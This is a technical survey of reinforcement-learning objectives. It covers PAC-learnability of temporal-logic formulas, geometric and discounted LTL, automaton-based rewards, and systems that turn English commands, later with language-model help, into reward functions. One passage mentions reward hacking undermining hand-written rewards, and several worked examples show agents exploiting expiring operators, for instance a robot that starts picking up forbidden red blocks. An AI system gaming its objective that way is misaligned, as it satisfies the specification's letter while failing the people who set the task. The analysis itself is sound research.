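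A finitary formula can be learned with a PAC guarantee because it is settled within some number of steps H. It therefore translates into a reward with a fixed horizon, and PAC algorithms already existed for such tasks. Rare transitions matter little here because they are unlikely to occur within H steps. If the robot has to get the box within 100 pulls and p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds only about once in 10,000 attempts, so choosing the wrong arm barely lowers the chance of success.

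Finitary formulas can still require many samples to learn. Yang and colleagues' bound contains terms in H³ and H⁴, so making the deadline H ten times as long can raise the bound by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The bound also grows with the size of the automaton, which can be very large for a long formula. Finitary formulas get long in plain LTL. For example, "stay dry for 100 steps" needs 100 terms joined by "and".

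### What the experiments add

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing algorithms slow down as the theory predicts. They combined five ways of turning an LTL formula into rewards, including the 2014 method of Sadigh and colleagues, with three standard learning algorithms. They ran all 15 combinations on the two-exit environment, using five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and between 10 and 100,000 samples. For each setting, they estimated how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the optimum.

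For every value of p, this frequency rose from near 0 to near 1 as the number of samples grew, but it rose later for smaller p. All the algorithms converged within 100,000 samples, though some settings were adjusted to ensure this. Results were similar in a second test, on a grid where the agent's moves sometimes fail and some cells trap it.

Yang and colleagues write that the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate grows "exponentially" as p falls, but their own lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/p, from about 15 samples at p = 0.1 to 160 at 0.01 and 1,609 at 0.001. The actual requirement could grow faster than this bound, though the experiment's range rules out most faster growth. If the requirement doubled whenever 1/p rose by 50, it would increase almost a millionfold between p = 0.1 and p = 0.001. Starting from at least 15 samples, it would end far above 100,000, outside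 that range. They probably wrote "exponentially" because each p they tested is about a third of the one before, so a requirement proportional to 1/p roughly triples at each step.

The theorem doesn't depend on this, since it requires only that the number of samples needed rises without limit. In the experiments, that number also rises for algorithms used in practice, at values of p that are not especially small.

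### Objectives that discount the distant future

The 2021 result left open which objectives outside LTL are learnable. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) answered much of this question in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, using a condition that depends only on the objective. They treat an objective as a function that assigns a score to every infinite sequence of states and actions. The objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a horizon H such that any two sequences with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other.

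Discounted reward meets this condition. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible total is 100, and all rewards after step 459 together add less than 1. An LTL formula scores each sequence 1 or 0. For ε below 1, two scores within ε of each other must be equal, so the first H steps must determine whether the formula is true. This is the definition of a finitary formula, so the 2021 and 2023 results agree about LTL.

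The proof cuts every sequence off at step H and scores it as if some fixed action and state repeated forever afterwards. This changes each score only slightly and turns the problem into a task with a fixed horizon, which a known algorithm can learn. If the objective is also computable, meaning that a program can approximate its score as closely as desired by reading enough of the sequence, then a program can compute H and run the whole learning procedure.

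Yang and colleagues dropped the requirement that N be polynomial. Their construction treats each complete history as a separate state. With 100 tiles, four actions and a horizon of 459 steps, the storeroom has more than 10^1,000 histories. The theorem shows that a finite number of samples is enough, but it doesn't provide a practical algorithm.

The guarantee covers reward machines with discounted rewards, although these already reduce to ordinary discounted problems. It also covers geometric LTL, whose operators each expire with probability e per step. The proof uses a horizon long enough that all the operators are likely to expire together at some step, since nothing after that step can affect the formula. For ε = 0.05 and e = 0.01, this horizon is about 300 steps with one operator, 30,000 with two and 3 million with three. These are upper limits, and many formulas may need much shorter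 horizons, but the guarantee weakens quickly as formulas get longer.

The theorem also applies to methods that translate LTL into rewards with adjustable discount factors, such as one that Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020. The translated objective is learnable for any fixed discount factors. But the factors that make it match the formula depend on the unknown transition probabilities, as in Sadigh and colleagues' method, so the guarantee covers the translated objective and not the formula. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) makes the same criticism in practical terms, that methods with proofs of optimality don't make clear how to choose the settings their proofs depend on.

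Yang (2025), in *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives*, observes that reward hacking undermines the guarantees for hand-written rewards in the same way.

### Asking for less than every environment

A guarantee for every possible environment is arguably more than anyone needs. No real storeroom has a box that moves only once in a million pulls, and a designer who found one would want the robot to stop pulling it.

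This reply works well for "eventually" but less well for "always". A robot that acts once per second takes about 31 million steps in a year. If each step carries a one-in-a-million chance of a skid, the robot has almost no chance of staying dry all year, yet a test of 10,000 steps would probably show nothing wrong. Such rare events matter because long-running robots are a main reason for writing "always".

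A designer can recover the guarantee with some knowledge of the environment, such as which transitions are possible, even without their probabilities. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, note that Fu and Topcu's 2014 algorithm relied on this knowledge. It solves the two-action example immediately, because the agent only has to know whether each action can ever leave the good state.

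Another option is to know a lower limit p_min on all the non-zero transition probabilities. If an action had an exit, the chance of missing it in n tries would be at most (1 − p_min)^n. Concluding with 95% confidence that there is no exit therefore takes about 300 tries without one if p_min = 0.01, and about 3 million if p_min = 0.000001. Brázdil and colleagues used this kind of knowledge in 2014, and Ashok and colleagues in 2019. The 2019 algorithm can also stop when its time runs out and report the best ε it can prove, but this can be as bad as 1, which is no guarantee.

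Perez and colleagues instead use a measure of how soon a run shows its long-term behaviour, similar to the mixing times used for average rewards. Under a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, a run eventually enters, with probability 1, a set of states that it never leaves. It then keeps visiting every state in that set. The policy's ε-recurrence time T is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state in such a set twice. For an MDP, T is the largest value over all these policies.

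The algorithm treats any action that it has tried fewer than k times in a state as if it led straight to success. The best policy in this optimistic model therefore leads the agent towards unfamiliar actions. The agent follows it for T steps, updates the model and repeats, until the policy can no longer reach anything unfamiliar within T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is within 6ε of optimal. The number of samples grows roughly as |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, which is polynomial if the bound is allowed to depend on T.

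In one experiment by Perez and colleagues, an agent had to keep visiting two cells of a small grid while avoiding a trap. Combined with the automaton, the problem had 12 states, four actions and a recurrence time of 19 steps. With ε set to 0.05 and δ to 0.1, their formula requires the agent to try each action in each state about 71 million times before it counts as familiar. Training took 40 minutes in simulation, but a robot that made one move per second could need more than a century. Even then, the guarantee is only that the result is within 0.3 of the optimum. The guarantee is correct, but the formula greatly overstates the experience needed for this grid. Every policy they observed was optimal, and they suggest that k, the required number of tries, may be needlessly large.

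Someone also has to supply T, and Perez and colleagues show how to calculate an upper limit for it from p_min and the number of states. But in this grid, where the smallest probability is 0.2, the formula gives about 20 billion steps instead of 19.

Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, obtained a guarantee for "eventually reach the target" from the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps that successful runs take to reach the target. This average justifies a deadline. If successful runs take 50 steps on average, at most 1% of them can take more than 5,000, so a deadline of 5,000 steps lowers the satisfaction probability by at most 0.01. The deadline makes the task finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is enough to decide whether a run satisfies it.

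*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extended the idea to games where one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it. The number of samples is polynomial in the size of the game, the distance, 1/ε and 1/δ, even if the players use separate learning algorithms and don't see each other's states. But both must cooperate during training, because if the defender could end each practice game immediately by conceding, the attacker would never learn what to do in the rest of the game.

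All these methods need a lower bound on p_min, which the designer may not know. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent guess one. In stage k, the agent assumes that p_min is at least 1/2^k and aims for a policy within 1/2^k of optimal, with an error probability of 1/2^k. The early guesses may be wrong, but the assumption holds from some stage onwards. The error probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. An MDP also has only finitely many policies that pick one action per state, so there is a gap between the best value these policies achieve and the next best. Once 1/2^k is smaller than this gap, any such policy within 1/2^k of optimal is optimal.

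With probability 1, the agent produces only optimal policies after some finite stage. This is stronger than earlier results for LTL, in which policies only approached the optimum or bad policies could keep recurring. But it is not a PAC guarantee, because the agent can't tell when it has reached that stage. If the smallest probability is one in a million, the assumption first holds at stage 20, but the agent can't distinguish stage 20 from stage 19 by anything it observes.

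Palasamudram and colleagues tested a version with practical adjustments on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each. In the median benchmark, the learned policy's success rate settled at stage 2. The agent also computes upper and lower limits on the best achievable probability of success, which would show how good its policy is. In a dining philosophers benchmark, the policy was optimal at stage 2, but these limits only began to converge around stage 16.

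## Temporal operators that expire: geometric LTL and other relaxations

A deadline makes a task learnable, but a fixed deadline of H steps requires the learner to count steps, which can multiply the number of states by H. Littman and colleagues avoid this by making the deadline random. In geometric LTL (GLTL), a temporal operator has the same chance e of expiring at every step, so the specification needs extra states only to track events, such as picking up the box, not elapsed time.

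- ◇ₑφ ("eventually") holds if φ comes true before the operator expires.
- □ₑφ ("always") holds if φ stays true until the operator expires.
- φ Uₑ ψ ("until") holds if ψ comes true before the operator expires and φ holds at every step before that.

An operator lasts about 1/e steps on average, so e = 0.01 gives the robot roughly 100 steps. (Littman and colleagues write μ, which is the chance of surviving a step in one part of their paper and the chance of expiring in another.)

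### From a formula to a reward

A program turns the formula into a specification MDP, a small MDP that tracks progress on the task and has one accepting and one rejecting end. For ¬wet Uₑ box, it needs only one other state, "pending":

| What the robot observes | What happens |
|---|---|
| *box* | Accept |
| *wet*, not *box* | Reject |
| neither | Reject with probability e, otherwise stay pending |

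The program builds longer formulas from shorter ones. Negation swaps acceptance and rejection. "And" runs two specifications side by side, accepting once both have accepted and rejecting as soon as either rejects. "Always" restarts its inner formula each time that formula accepts, and "eventually" restarts it each time it rejects.

As with an automaton, the program then pairs every state of the environment with every state of the specification. A run stops when the specification reaches its accepting or rejecting state, and accepting earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is therefore the probability of satisfying the formula, taken over both the robot's random slips and the random expiry of the operators.

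Suppose an agent is in a good state that it leaves with probability q per step, and let V be its probability of satisfying □ₑgood. With probability e, the operator expires now and the agent succeeds. Otherwise the agent has to stay in the good state, which it does with probability 1 − q, and then it is back where it started:

V = e + (1 − e)(1 − q)V

V = e / (e + q − eq)

Littman and colleagues give e/(e + q), which leaves out a small term. With e = 0.1, plain LTL and GLTL compare as follows:

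| q | LTL | GLTL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.92 |

V changes fastest near q = 0, where it falls at a rate of (1 − e)/e, or 9, per unit of q. An error of 0.001 in q therefore changes V by at most 0.009. The agent no longer has to determine whether q is exactly zero, which no finite number of trials could establish.

### Two grid worlds

Littman and colleagues demonstrated GLTL on two grids of 25 cells. The task was to reach a red cell without touching a blue one, and then go to a green cell:

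(¬blue Uₑ red) ∧ ◇ₑ(red ∧ ◇ₑgreen)

Each move had a 0.02 probability of going in one of the three other directions. Combining a grid with the specification produced an MDP with 98 states. In one grid, blue cells formed a partial wall between red and green. The agent went around the wall to reach red and then straight through it to reach green, because the specification bans blue only until the agent reaches red.

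The demonstration shows that the translation works and that one formula can produce sensible paths in two layouts, but it tests little else. Littman and colleagues solved the joint problem as a planning task, so the agent did not learn by trial and error. They show one path per grid and report neither the value of e nor any success rates. They argue that an ordinary reward would work poorly here because the agent might stop at red, but a reward machine with a few states would solve that problem.

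### Does one value of e suit every environment?

GLTL solves the slip example that motivated it. The safer action is better for every slip probability below 1 and every value of e, because the other action always leads to rejection.

The choice is less stable when a robot has to weigh speed against reliability. Suppose one path reaches the box in 3 steps but succeeds only 80% of the time, while another takes 15 steps and always succeeds. Under ◇ₑbox, the operator must not expire during any of a path's n steps, which has probability (1 − e)ⁿ.

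| e | 3 steps, 80% reliable | 15 steps, certain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.753 | 0.739 |
| 0.01 | 0.776 | 0.860 |

The robot takes the risky path if e is above about 0.018. If a programmer divides the floor into tiles half as wide, the paths take 6 and 30 steps, and the threshold falls to about 0.009. At e = 0.01 the robot now prefers the risky path, by 0.753 to 0.740, although neither the storeroom nor the instruction has changed.

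This happens because ◇ₑbox is equivalent to an ordinary discounted reward. If the robot reaches the box at step n, both ◇ₑbox and a reward of 1 with γ = 1 − e are worth (1 − e)ⁿ. The 2021 theorem that no discounted reward matches ◇goal in every environment therefore applies to GLTL too.

A defender of GLTL can argue that a designer can choose e in advance from what the task requires, unlike a penalty for wet tiles. If someone needs the box within a couple of minutes, the designer can express e per second and let the program convert it to steps. Halving the tile size then halves e per step, and the robot returns to the slow but certain path. In a storeroom that really is twice as large, that path is more likely to take too long, so the robot arguably should switch paths, even though plain LTL sets no time limit.

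Geometric expiry suits tasks that could lapse at any moment, but few deadlines are like that. With e = 0.01, the operator has a 14% chance of expiring within the first 15 steps, even if the designer only meant "within 100 steps or so". The formula defines success the same way everywhere, but e also determines how much delay matters, and the right value may differ from one building to the next.

### When operators are nested

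Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) object in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that the meaning of GLTL formulas is unclear when operators are nested. The construction rules give every formula a value, but that value can be strange.

Suppose a robot starts at the door and never leaves, and its task is ◇ₑ□ₑdoor, "get to the door and stay there". At each step, the inner "always" expires with probability e, which counts as success. If it doesn't, the outer "eventually" expires with probability e, which counts as failure. The robot therefore satisfies the formula with probability 1/(2 − e), which is only slightly more than half when e is small, even though it behaves perfectly.

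A second robot steps in and out of the doorway forever. Each time it leaves, the inner formula fails and "eventually" restarts it, but on each visit "always" may expire before the robot leaves. The robot succeeds with probability 1/(3 − 3e + e²), about one third, whereas in LTL its probability of success is zero.

These values can reverse the robot's choice. Suppose the only way to stay at the door for good is an action that works with probability 0.6 and otherwise locks the robot out. With e = 0.01, that action has a value of 0.302 and stepping in and out has a value of 0.337, so the robot steps in and out. A smaller e doesn't help, because the two values approach 0.300 and 0.333 as e goes to 0.

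### Discounted LTL

Alur and colleagues studied another logic, discounted LTL, which Almagor, Boker and Kupferman had introduced for checking systems. It gives each run a score between 0 and 1 and involves no random expiry. If λ is the discount factor:

- ◇φ scores λⁿ if φ first comes true at step n, and 0 if it never does.
- □φ scores 1 − λⁿ if φ first fails at step n, and 1 if it never does.
- "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher.

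For a single operator with λ = 1 − e, this score equals the GLTL probability, but the two logics differ on nested formulas. In ◇□door, a stay of m steps that begins at step n scores λⁿ(1 − λᵐ), and the run gets the score of its best stay. With λ = 0.99, standing at the door forever scores 1 and stepping in and out scores 0.01, so the robot chooses the action that works 60% of the time.

Alur and colleagues proved that discounted LTL is PAC-learnable. To get within 0.05 of the optimum with λ = 0.99, the learner can ignore everything after about 300 steps, however many operators the formula has. But the proof lets the policy depend on the whole history of labels, so it doesn't provide a practical algorithm.

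If all the operators share one discount factor, a program can build a finite reward machine whose discounted total equals the score. For "or", the combined machine runs the machines for both halves and tracks which one is ahead. Once the lead is too large to overturn, it drops the other. With different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory. Alur and colleagues prove this with an example in which the agent spends a random time in its starting state, and the longer it was there, the longer it should stay in the next one.

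The trade-off between time and risk remains and can produce odd behaviour. Suppose the direct route to the box crosses a wet tile just before the end, and the only dry route takes 100 steps. The task is ◇box ∧ □¬wet, with λ = 0.99. The dry route scores 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. If the robot instead waits beside the wet tile until step 69 and then crosses it, both halves of the formula score about 0.5, and so does the run. The robot therefore waits and gets wet, even though the dry route is certain to satisfy the LTL formula.

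GLTL has the same problem in a different form. Its policy can depend on which operators have expired, so the robot waits until the ban on wet tiles expires and then crosses. This strategy also succeeds about half the time.

### The error in the 2014 translation

Other methods keep the LTL objective and relax only the reward, which they derive from an automaton. Learning from this reward gives the right policy once some setting is close enough to a limit. Sadigh and colleagues did this in 2014 with a Rabin automaton, which can have several pairs of good and bad state sets. A run has to meet the condition for only one pair, so their method builds a reward function and learns a policy for each pair.

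Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the 2014 guarantee is false. Even if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every learned policy may satisfy it with a lower probability.

Their counterexample has four tiles in a square, which could be a corner of the storeroom. The robot starts at the top left, the chargers are at the top right and bottom left, and the bottom right tile is wet. The robot can rest or go. Going moves it to the horizontal neighbour with probability p and to the vertical neighbour otherwise. The task is to end up at either charger for good without ever touching the wet tile. The robot can always succeed by going once and then resting.

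Each charger has its own Rabin pair, however, so each reward function favours only one charger. Under the reward for the top right, a robot that lands at the bottom left goes again. It then reaches the wet tile with probability p and otherwise returns to the start. If x is its overall probability of success, then

x = p + (1 − p)²x, so x = 1/(2 − p)

The reward for the other charger leads to a success probability of 1/(1 + p). At p = 0.5, both learned policies succeed only two thirds of the time. No discount factor or penalty fixes this, because neither reward function expresses the task of reaching either charger.

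Hahn and colleagues found another flaw, which occurs even with a single pair and no bad states. The reward depends on how often the agent visits good states, while the formula only requires that the visits never stop. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives a simple case in which one action is certain to lead to a good state on every second step. Another action leads, with probability α, to a good state on every step, and otherwise to none. The second action has the higher expected discounted reward when α exceeds 1/(1 + γ), a threshold that falls towards one half as γ approaches 1.

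### Rewards that match LTL only in a limit

Hahn and colleagues replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. A run succeeds if it makes infinitely many accepting transitions, so there are no separate Rabin pairs to choose from, but the agent may have to guess. For ◇□door, it chooses when to declare that it will stay at the door from then on. After that, each step at the door is accepting, and leaving is a permanent failure.

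Every accepting transition then ends the run with probability 1 − ζ and a reward of 1. A run that keeps accepting eventually ends this way, so how often it accepts no longer matters. The remaining error comes from runs that accept N times and then fail, since they still collect the reward with probability 1 − ζᴺ. Hahn and colleagues proved that this error does not affect the choice of policy when ζ is above some threshold. If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, any ζ between 0 and 1 works.

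In practice, ζ matters even then. One of their tests offered a choice between two chains of states. The first had many accepting transitions but ended in failure, while the second had none until its end, where it accepted forever. If a failing chain has 20 accepting transitions and ζ is 0.5, it earns the reward with probability 0.999999, which is too close to 1 to distinguish during learning. With low values of ζ, Q-learning gave the two chains equal value, and the resulting mixed policy succeeded half the time. Q-learning found the correct choice only when ζ was high.

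A high ζ delays the reward, because a run with ζ = 0.99 makes about 100 accepting transitions before it ends. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that this requires long training episodes and proposed a shaped reward to reduce the delay.

Voloshin and colleagues pay a reward of 1 at every accepting state and discount later rewards by γ only when the agent is in such a state. Time spent elsewhere costs nothing. They call this eventual discounting. After multiplication by 1 − γ, its value is the same as the success probability in Hahn and colleagues' construction with ζ = γ. Their contribution is a bound on the error for any given γ. The learned policy's satisfaction probability is within

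2 log(1/γ) × O

of the optimum, where O is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes in its failed runs. With γ = 0.99 and O = 5, the loss is at most 0.10. With O = 10,000, the bound says nothing. Voloshin and colleagues reply that a policy which succeeds 10,000 times before failing is very hard to tell from a correct one, and they suspect that no method can avoid this without strong assumptions.

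They tested five tasks, including a grid world, a Pacman game and a driving simulator, and report that the agents learned to satisfy the formulas. The baseline also used eventual discounting and lacked only their method for reusing experience. The experiments therefore show that reusing experience usually speeds up learning, but they don't compare eventual discounting with other reward schemes.

Q-learning can fail when some steps are undiscounted. If every table entry starts at 1, an agent that waits in a loop keeps updating the entry for "wait" to the value of the same state, which is still 1, and never learns that waiting achieves nothing. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) therefore discounts every step, using factors of 0.99 in accepting states and 0.99999 elsewhere in its experiments.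 In one experiment, a robot learned to take a longer route instead of a short one with a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell. The paper also reports that an earlier reward based on Büchi automata, which Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening proposed in 2018, can miss policies that succeed with probability 1.

### The same choices under each objective

The table compares the objectives on a few simple policies. It uses e = 0.01, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.99, and multiplies eventual discounting by 1 − γ to put it on the same scale as the others.

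| Policy and task | LTL | GLTL | Discounted LTL | Eventual discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the good state with probability 0.0001 per step (□good) | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Reaches the box for certain in 15 steps (◇box) | 1 | 0.860 | 0.860 | 1 |
| Stands at the door forever (◇□door) | 1 | 0.503 | 1 | 1 |
| Steps in and out of the doorway forever (◇□door) | 0 | 0.337 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

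Eventual discounting comes closest to LTL, but it has no PAC guarantee, because a robot can wait any length of time without penalty. In the first row, all three relaxations give e/(e + q − eq). Suppose the alternative is an action that keeps the agent in the good state forever with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails at once. This action is better under LTL, but the policy that scores 0.990 is better under the relaxations. The relaxations agree with LTL only if e is below about 0.0009, and the designer can't calculate that threshold without knowing q.

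LTL may not give the right ranking here. The policy it ranks lower lasts 10,000 steps on average, or nearly three hours at one step per second. That is clearly better than a 10% chance of immediate failure if the job takes two minutes, but it is far too short if a robot has to run for a year.

Jothimurugan and colleagues write in their 2025 tutorial that eventual discounting preserves optimal behaviour. This is true for ◇box at any γ, but for □good only if γ is close enough to 1.

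### Approaching the limit during training

Recent methods try to free the designer from choosing a fixed setting. The 2024 translation of LTL into average rewards includes a learning procedure that solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors approaching 1. Palasamudram and colleagues (2026) point out that these factors are unrelated to the environment's structure, so the procedure gives no indication of when its policy becomes optimal. The procedure also had no implementation. Their own algorithm refines a guess of the smallest transition probability and uses no rewards.

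Their algorithm handles only "eventually reach a target", but they argue that this is the core of every LTL task. The combined environment and automaton have a set of states from which the agent can succeed with probability 1. This set depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. The best policy for the whole formula is the one most likely to reach that set and then succeed from there.

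*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also drops discounting. It uses Büchi automata to describe continuing tasks, which have no natural end. Average reward suits such tasks because a delay at the start doesn't affect the long-run average. GLTL and discounted LTL, by contrast, penalize a robot for starting late, through e and λ.

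## Translating natural-language commands into reward functions

Every method so far starts from a formula or a machine that somebody has already written. Most people who want a robot to fetch something can't write temporal logic, but they can ask for it in English. Researchers at Brown University and their collaborators therefore worked on translating English commands into reward functions.

Earlier systems usually translated a command into a list of actions. For "take the block to the blue room", the list might be three steps east and four steps north. This list fails if the robot's wheels slip or if the block starts somewhere else. It also doesn't work for a robot that turns and drives forward instead of moving in compass directions. A reward function only defines success and leaves the actions to a planner, which can compute a new policy for each building and each robot. The policy also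 covers states that the robot reaches by accident, so the robot can still finish the task after a slip.

In *Translating English to Reward Functions* (2014), MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues trained a system on English commands paired with demonstrations. They assumed that each demonstration followed the best policy for some reward function, which let the system infer likely reward functions from the behaviour. IBM Model 2, a statistical translation model from the early 1990s, learned which English words tended to go with which parts of the reward. The group's *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (2015) showed that the learned translations also worked in new environments and on a robot with a different set of actions. *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment* extended the method to learn from a trainer's feedback instead of demonstrations.

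### From a sentence to a policy

The block command is an example from Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues (2017), in *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities*. Their simulated building, Cleanup World, has coloured rooms with open doors and objects that the robot can push. The command goes through four steps:

1. A language model translates the sentence into a lifted reward function, *blockInRoom block0 roomIsBlue*. This is a template that identifies the room by a description instead of a number.
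2. A program binds the description to a particular room. It looks up which room is blue in this building, finds room 1, and produces *blockInRoom block0 room1*.
3. This proposition becomes the reward. The robot earns a positive reward when the block is in room 1, and the task ends there.
4. A planner computes a policy for the resulting MDP. It can choose the sequence of rooms first, then the doors, and then the individual steps.

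If someone repaints the building so that room 2 is blue, only the binding changes. A translator without templates would have learned that "the blue room" means room 1, and the robot would now push the block into the wrong room. But the lookup in step 2 works only when descriptions are unique. In a building with two blue rooms, the program would need another way to choose between them.

### Coarse and detailed commands

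People give instructions at very different levels of detail. Arumugam and colleagues quote a forklift instructor who said both "Grab a pallet" and "Tilt back a little bit" within thirty seconds. Their planner therefore had three levels, with states that recorded rooms alone, rooms and doors, or exact positions. The system that translated commands had to choose a level as well as a reward function.

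To collect training data, they showed videos of ten tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site. The workers wrote a command for each video at a requested level of detail. This produced 3,047 usable commands, of which 1,309 were fine-grained, 872 medium and 866 coarse. Four models learned from nine tenths of the commands at a time and translated the rest:

| Model | Correct level | Correct reward |
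|---|---|---|
| IBM Model 2 | 79.9% | 27.3% |
| Neural network that ignores word order | 93.5% | 36.1% |
| Recurrent network with separate outputs for each level | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| Recurrent network with one shared output | 95.9% | 80.5% |

Most of the improvement came from using word order. Some tasks had several parts, such as going to the red room and then taking a chair to the green one, and a network that ignores word order can't match each colour to the right part. The score for IBM Model 2 probably understates the performance of the 2015 system, which also used models of likely tasks and behaviour to rule out implausible translations.

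Training on commands at only one level of detail worked badly for commands at another level. A recurrent network trained only on coarse commands correctly translated 88% of other coarse commands but only 14% of fine-grained ones.

Some errors came from the commands. The robot in the videos faced south, and some workers took its point of view and called that direction north. The best model translated 31% of "north" commands as "south". Other workers described the route for pushing a chair without mentioning the chair, so their commands looked like plain navigation.

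In an enlarged version of the building, the planner with three levels had the robot ready to move within one second on 90% of tasks, while a planner without levels took more than 20 seconds on half of them. The timing test covered only the 2,634 commands that the model had translated correctly, so the 90% does not account for translation errors.

All the videos started from the same layout of rooms and objects, so the 80% measures how well the model handled new wordings of familiar tasks. The templates should work in other buildings, but this experiment didn't test that. The translator also chose from a fixed list of rewards, so it couldn't produce a task that wasn't on the list.

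### Commands about actions

The command "Go three steps south, then two steps west" describes a route rather than a goal. A designer could add a reward for each such route, but the list would soon become very long. With four directions and up to ten steps in each part, there are 40 possible parts and 64,000 routes with three parts.

The model in *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* (Karamcheti, Williams and colleagues, 2017) first decides whether a command names a goal or an action. It turns goals into lifted reward functions for the planner and sends actions straight to the robot. It also predicts the type of task and its argument separately, so "go up" and "4" are two outputs instead of one entry in a list.

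The evaluation used 3,734 commands and command segments from the 2017 corpus. One test used combinations missing from the training data, which might include "up 3" and "down 4" but never "up 4". The earlier single-output network got 0% of these right because its list of outputs didn't contain them. A version with two outputs but a shared encoding of the sentence got 20.2%, and a version with two separate networks got 97.0%. On commands that named goals, all three models scored between 85% and 88%.

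People still had to split long commands into parts before the model could translate them. Karamcheti and colleagues also point out that the command "go to the blue room, but avoid going through the red hallway" is neither an action sequence nor an ordinary Markov reward.

### Learning from before and after

All these corpora paired each command with a reward function or an action sequence, which takes expert work. *Learning to Parse Natural Language to Grounded Reward Functions with Weak Supervision* (Williams, Rhee and colleagues, 2017) instead used pairs of pictures showing the world before and after the robot carries out the command. A parser generates logical expressions for the sentence and keeps those that are false in the first picture and true in the second.

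The parser builds an expression from the meanings of words and phrases, so it doesn't need a list of complete rewards. "Go by the red chair" becomes, in simplified notation, *near(agent, the red chair)*. "The room that the block is in" can also serve as the destination. The designer supplies a small starting dictionary, and the parser learns more entries from the data.

The first study used 500 commands for five types of task and reached an F1 score of 0.79. F1 combines the share of outputs that were correct with the share of commands translated correctly. A fuller paper with the same title, by Williams, Gopalan and colleagues, covered 23 tasks and 2,037 commands. Its F1 score was 0.82 after the researchers removed 174 vague or incorrect commands by hand, and 0.64 with those commands included.

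Checking two pictures is much faster than planning. On a small set of 50 training commands, their method learned in 87 seconds, while a version that ran a planner to check each candidate took between 6 and 14 hours and scored slightly lower. However, two pictures don't show the route, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't represent a command like "walk carefully along the river".

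### From English to temporal logic

*Sequence-to-Sequence Language Grounding of Non-Markovian Task Specifications* (Gopalan, Arumugam and colleagues, 2018) translates commands about routes and repetition into GLTL, the logic with expiring operators. For example, "Go through the yellow room to the blue room" becomes ◇(yellow ∧ ◇blue). A recurrent network takes the sentence as input and outputs the formula one symbol at a time.

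The dataset began with 501 commands about moving between rooms, plus 356 more from the 2017 corpus, and 345 commands about sorting blocks. Swapping colour words in the sentences and formulas expanded it to 3,382 navigation commands with 39 distinct formulas and 745 sorting commands with five.

Accuracy was about 93% on the original navigation commands and 95% on the expanded set. For sorting, it was 86–87% on the original commands and about 94% on the expanded set. The expanded sets may have been easier, since copies of one sentence with different colours could appear in both the training and test data. Accuracy on formulas absent from the training data was low enough that Gopalan and colleagues called generalizing to them an open problem.

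A correct translation didn't always produce the right behaviour either. In one simulation, a robot had to put every block except the red ones into a bin. After 5 to 10 blocks had appeared, it started picking up red ones too, because the operators in its formula were likely to have expired by then.

One of the published reference formulas also doesn't match its command. "Go to the blue room but avoid the red room" appears as ◇blue ∧ ¬□red. The second half means "not always in the red room", so a robot can walk through the red room and still satisfy it. "Never in the red room" would be □¬red. This may be only a misprint, but if the training data contained the same error, a network that reproduced it would have been counted as correct.

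Patel, Pavlick and Tellex (2020), in *Grounding Language to Non-Markovian Tasks with No Supervision of Task Specifications*, removed the need for experts to supply formulas for training. Their model learned from sentences and trajectories alone and interpreted 76.9% of commands correctly on average.

### Language models that write rewards

By 2023, large language models could write reward functions directly as program code, as in the early systems Text2Reward and Eureka. Eureka used an evolutionary search to improve its code and then trained a policy on the result. Reward programs are not limited to a fixed list of things to reward, but they usually mix the definition of the task with hints that help learning, which makes it hard to check whether the definition is right.

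In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a description and a picture of the environment and had it write a reward machine, the code for the machine's labelling function and an English instruction for each machine state. Over several rounds, a second model critiqued the draft and the first revised it. A person could do the critiquing instead.

Agents that learned from these machines solved long key-and-door tasks on which the baselines made no progress. They also learned to mine a diamond in a game similar to Minecraft where, without the machines, the reward was zero until the last step.

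People had to step in for three of the seven groups of tasks:

- In one, the machine ignored the possibility that the agent might drop the key after picking it up.
- In another, the rewards were too sparse, so a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms.
- In the robot-arm tasks, the reward values led the arm to grasp an object and then leave it where it was. A person rescaled them.

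The first of these was a mistake about how the task works, but the other two concerned reward shaping, so choosing numbers was still a problem.

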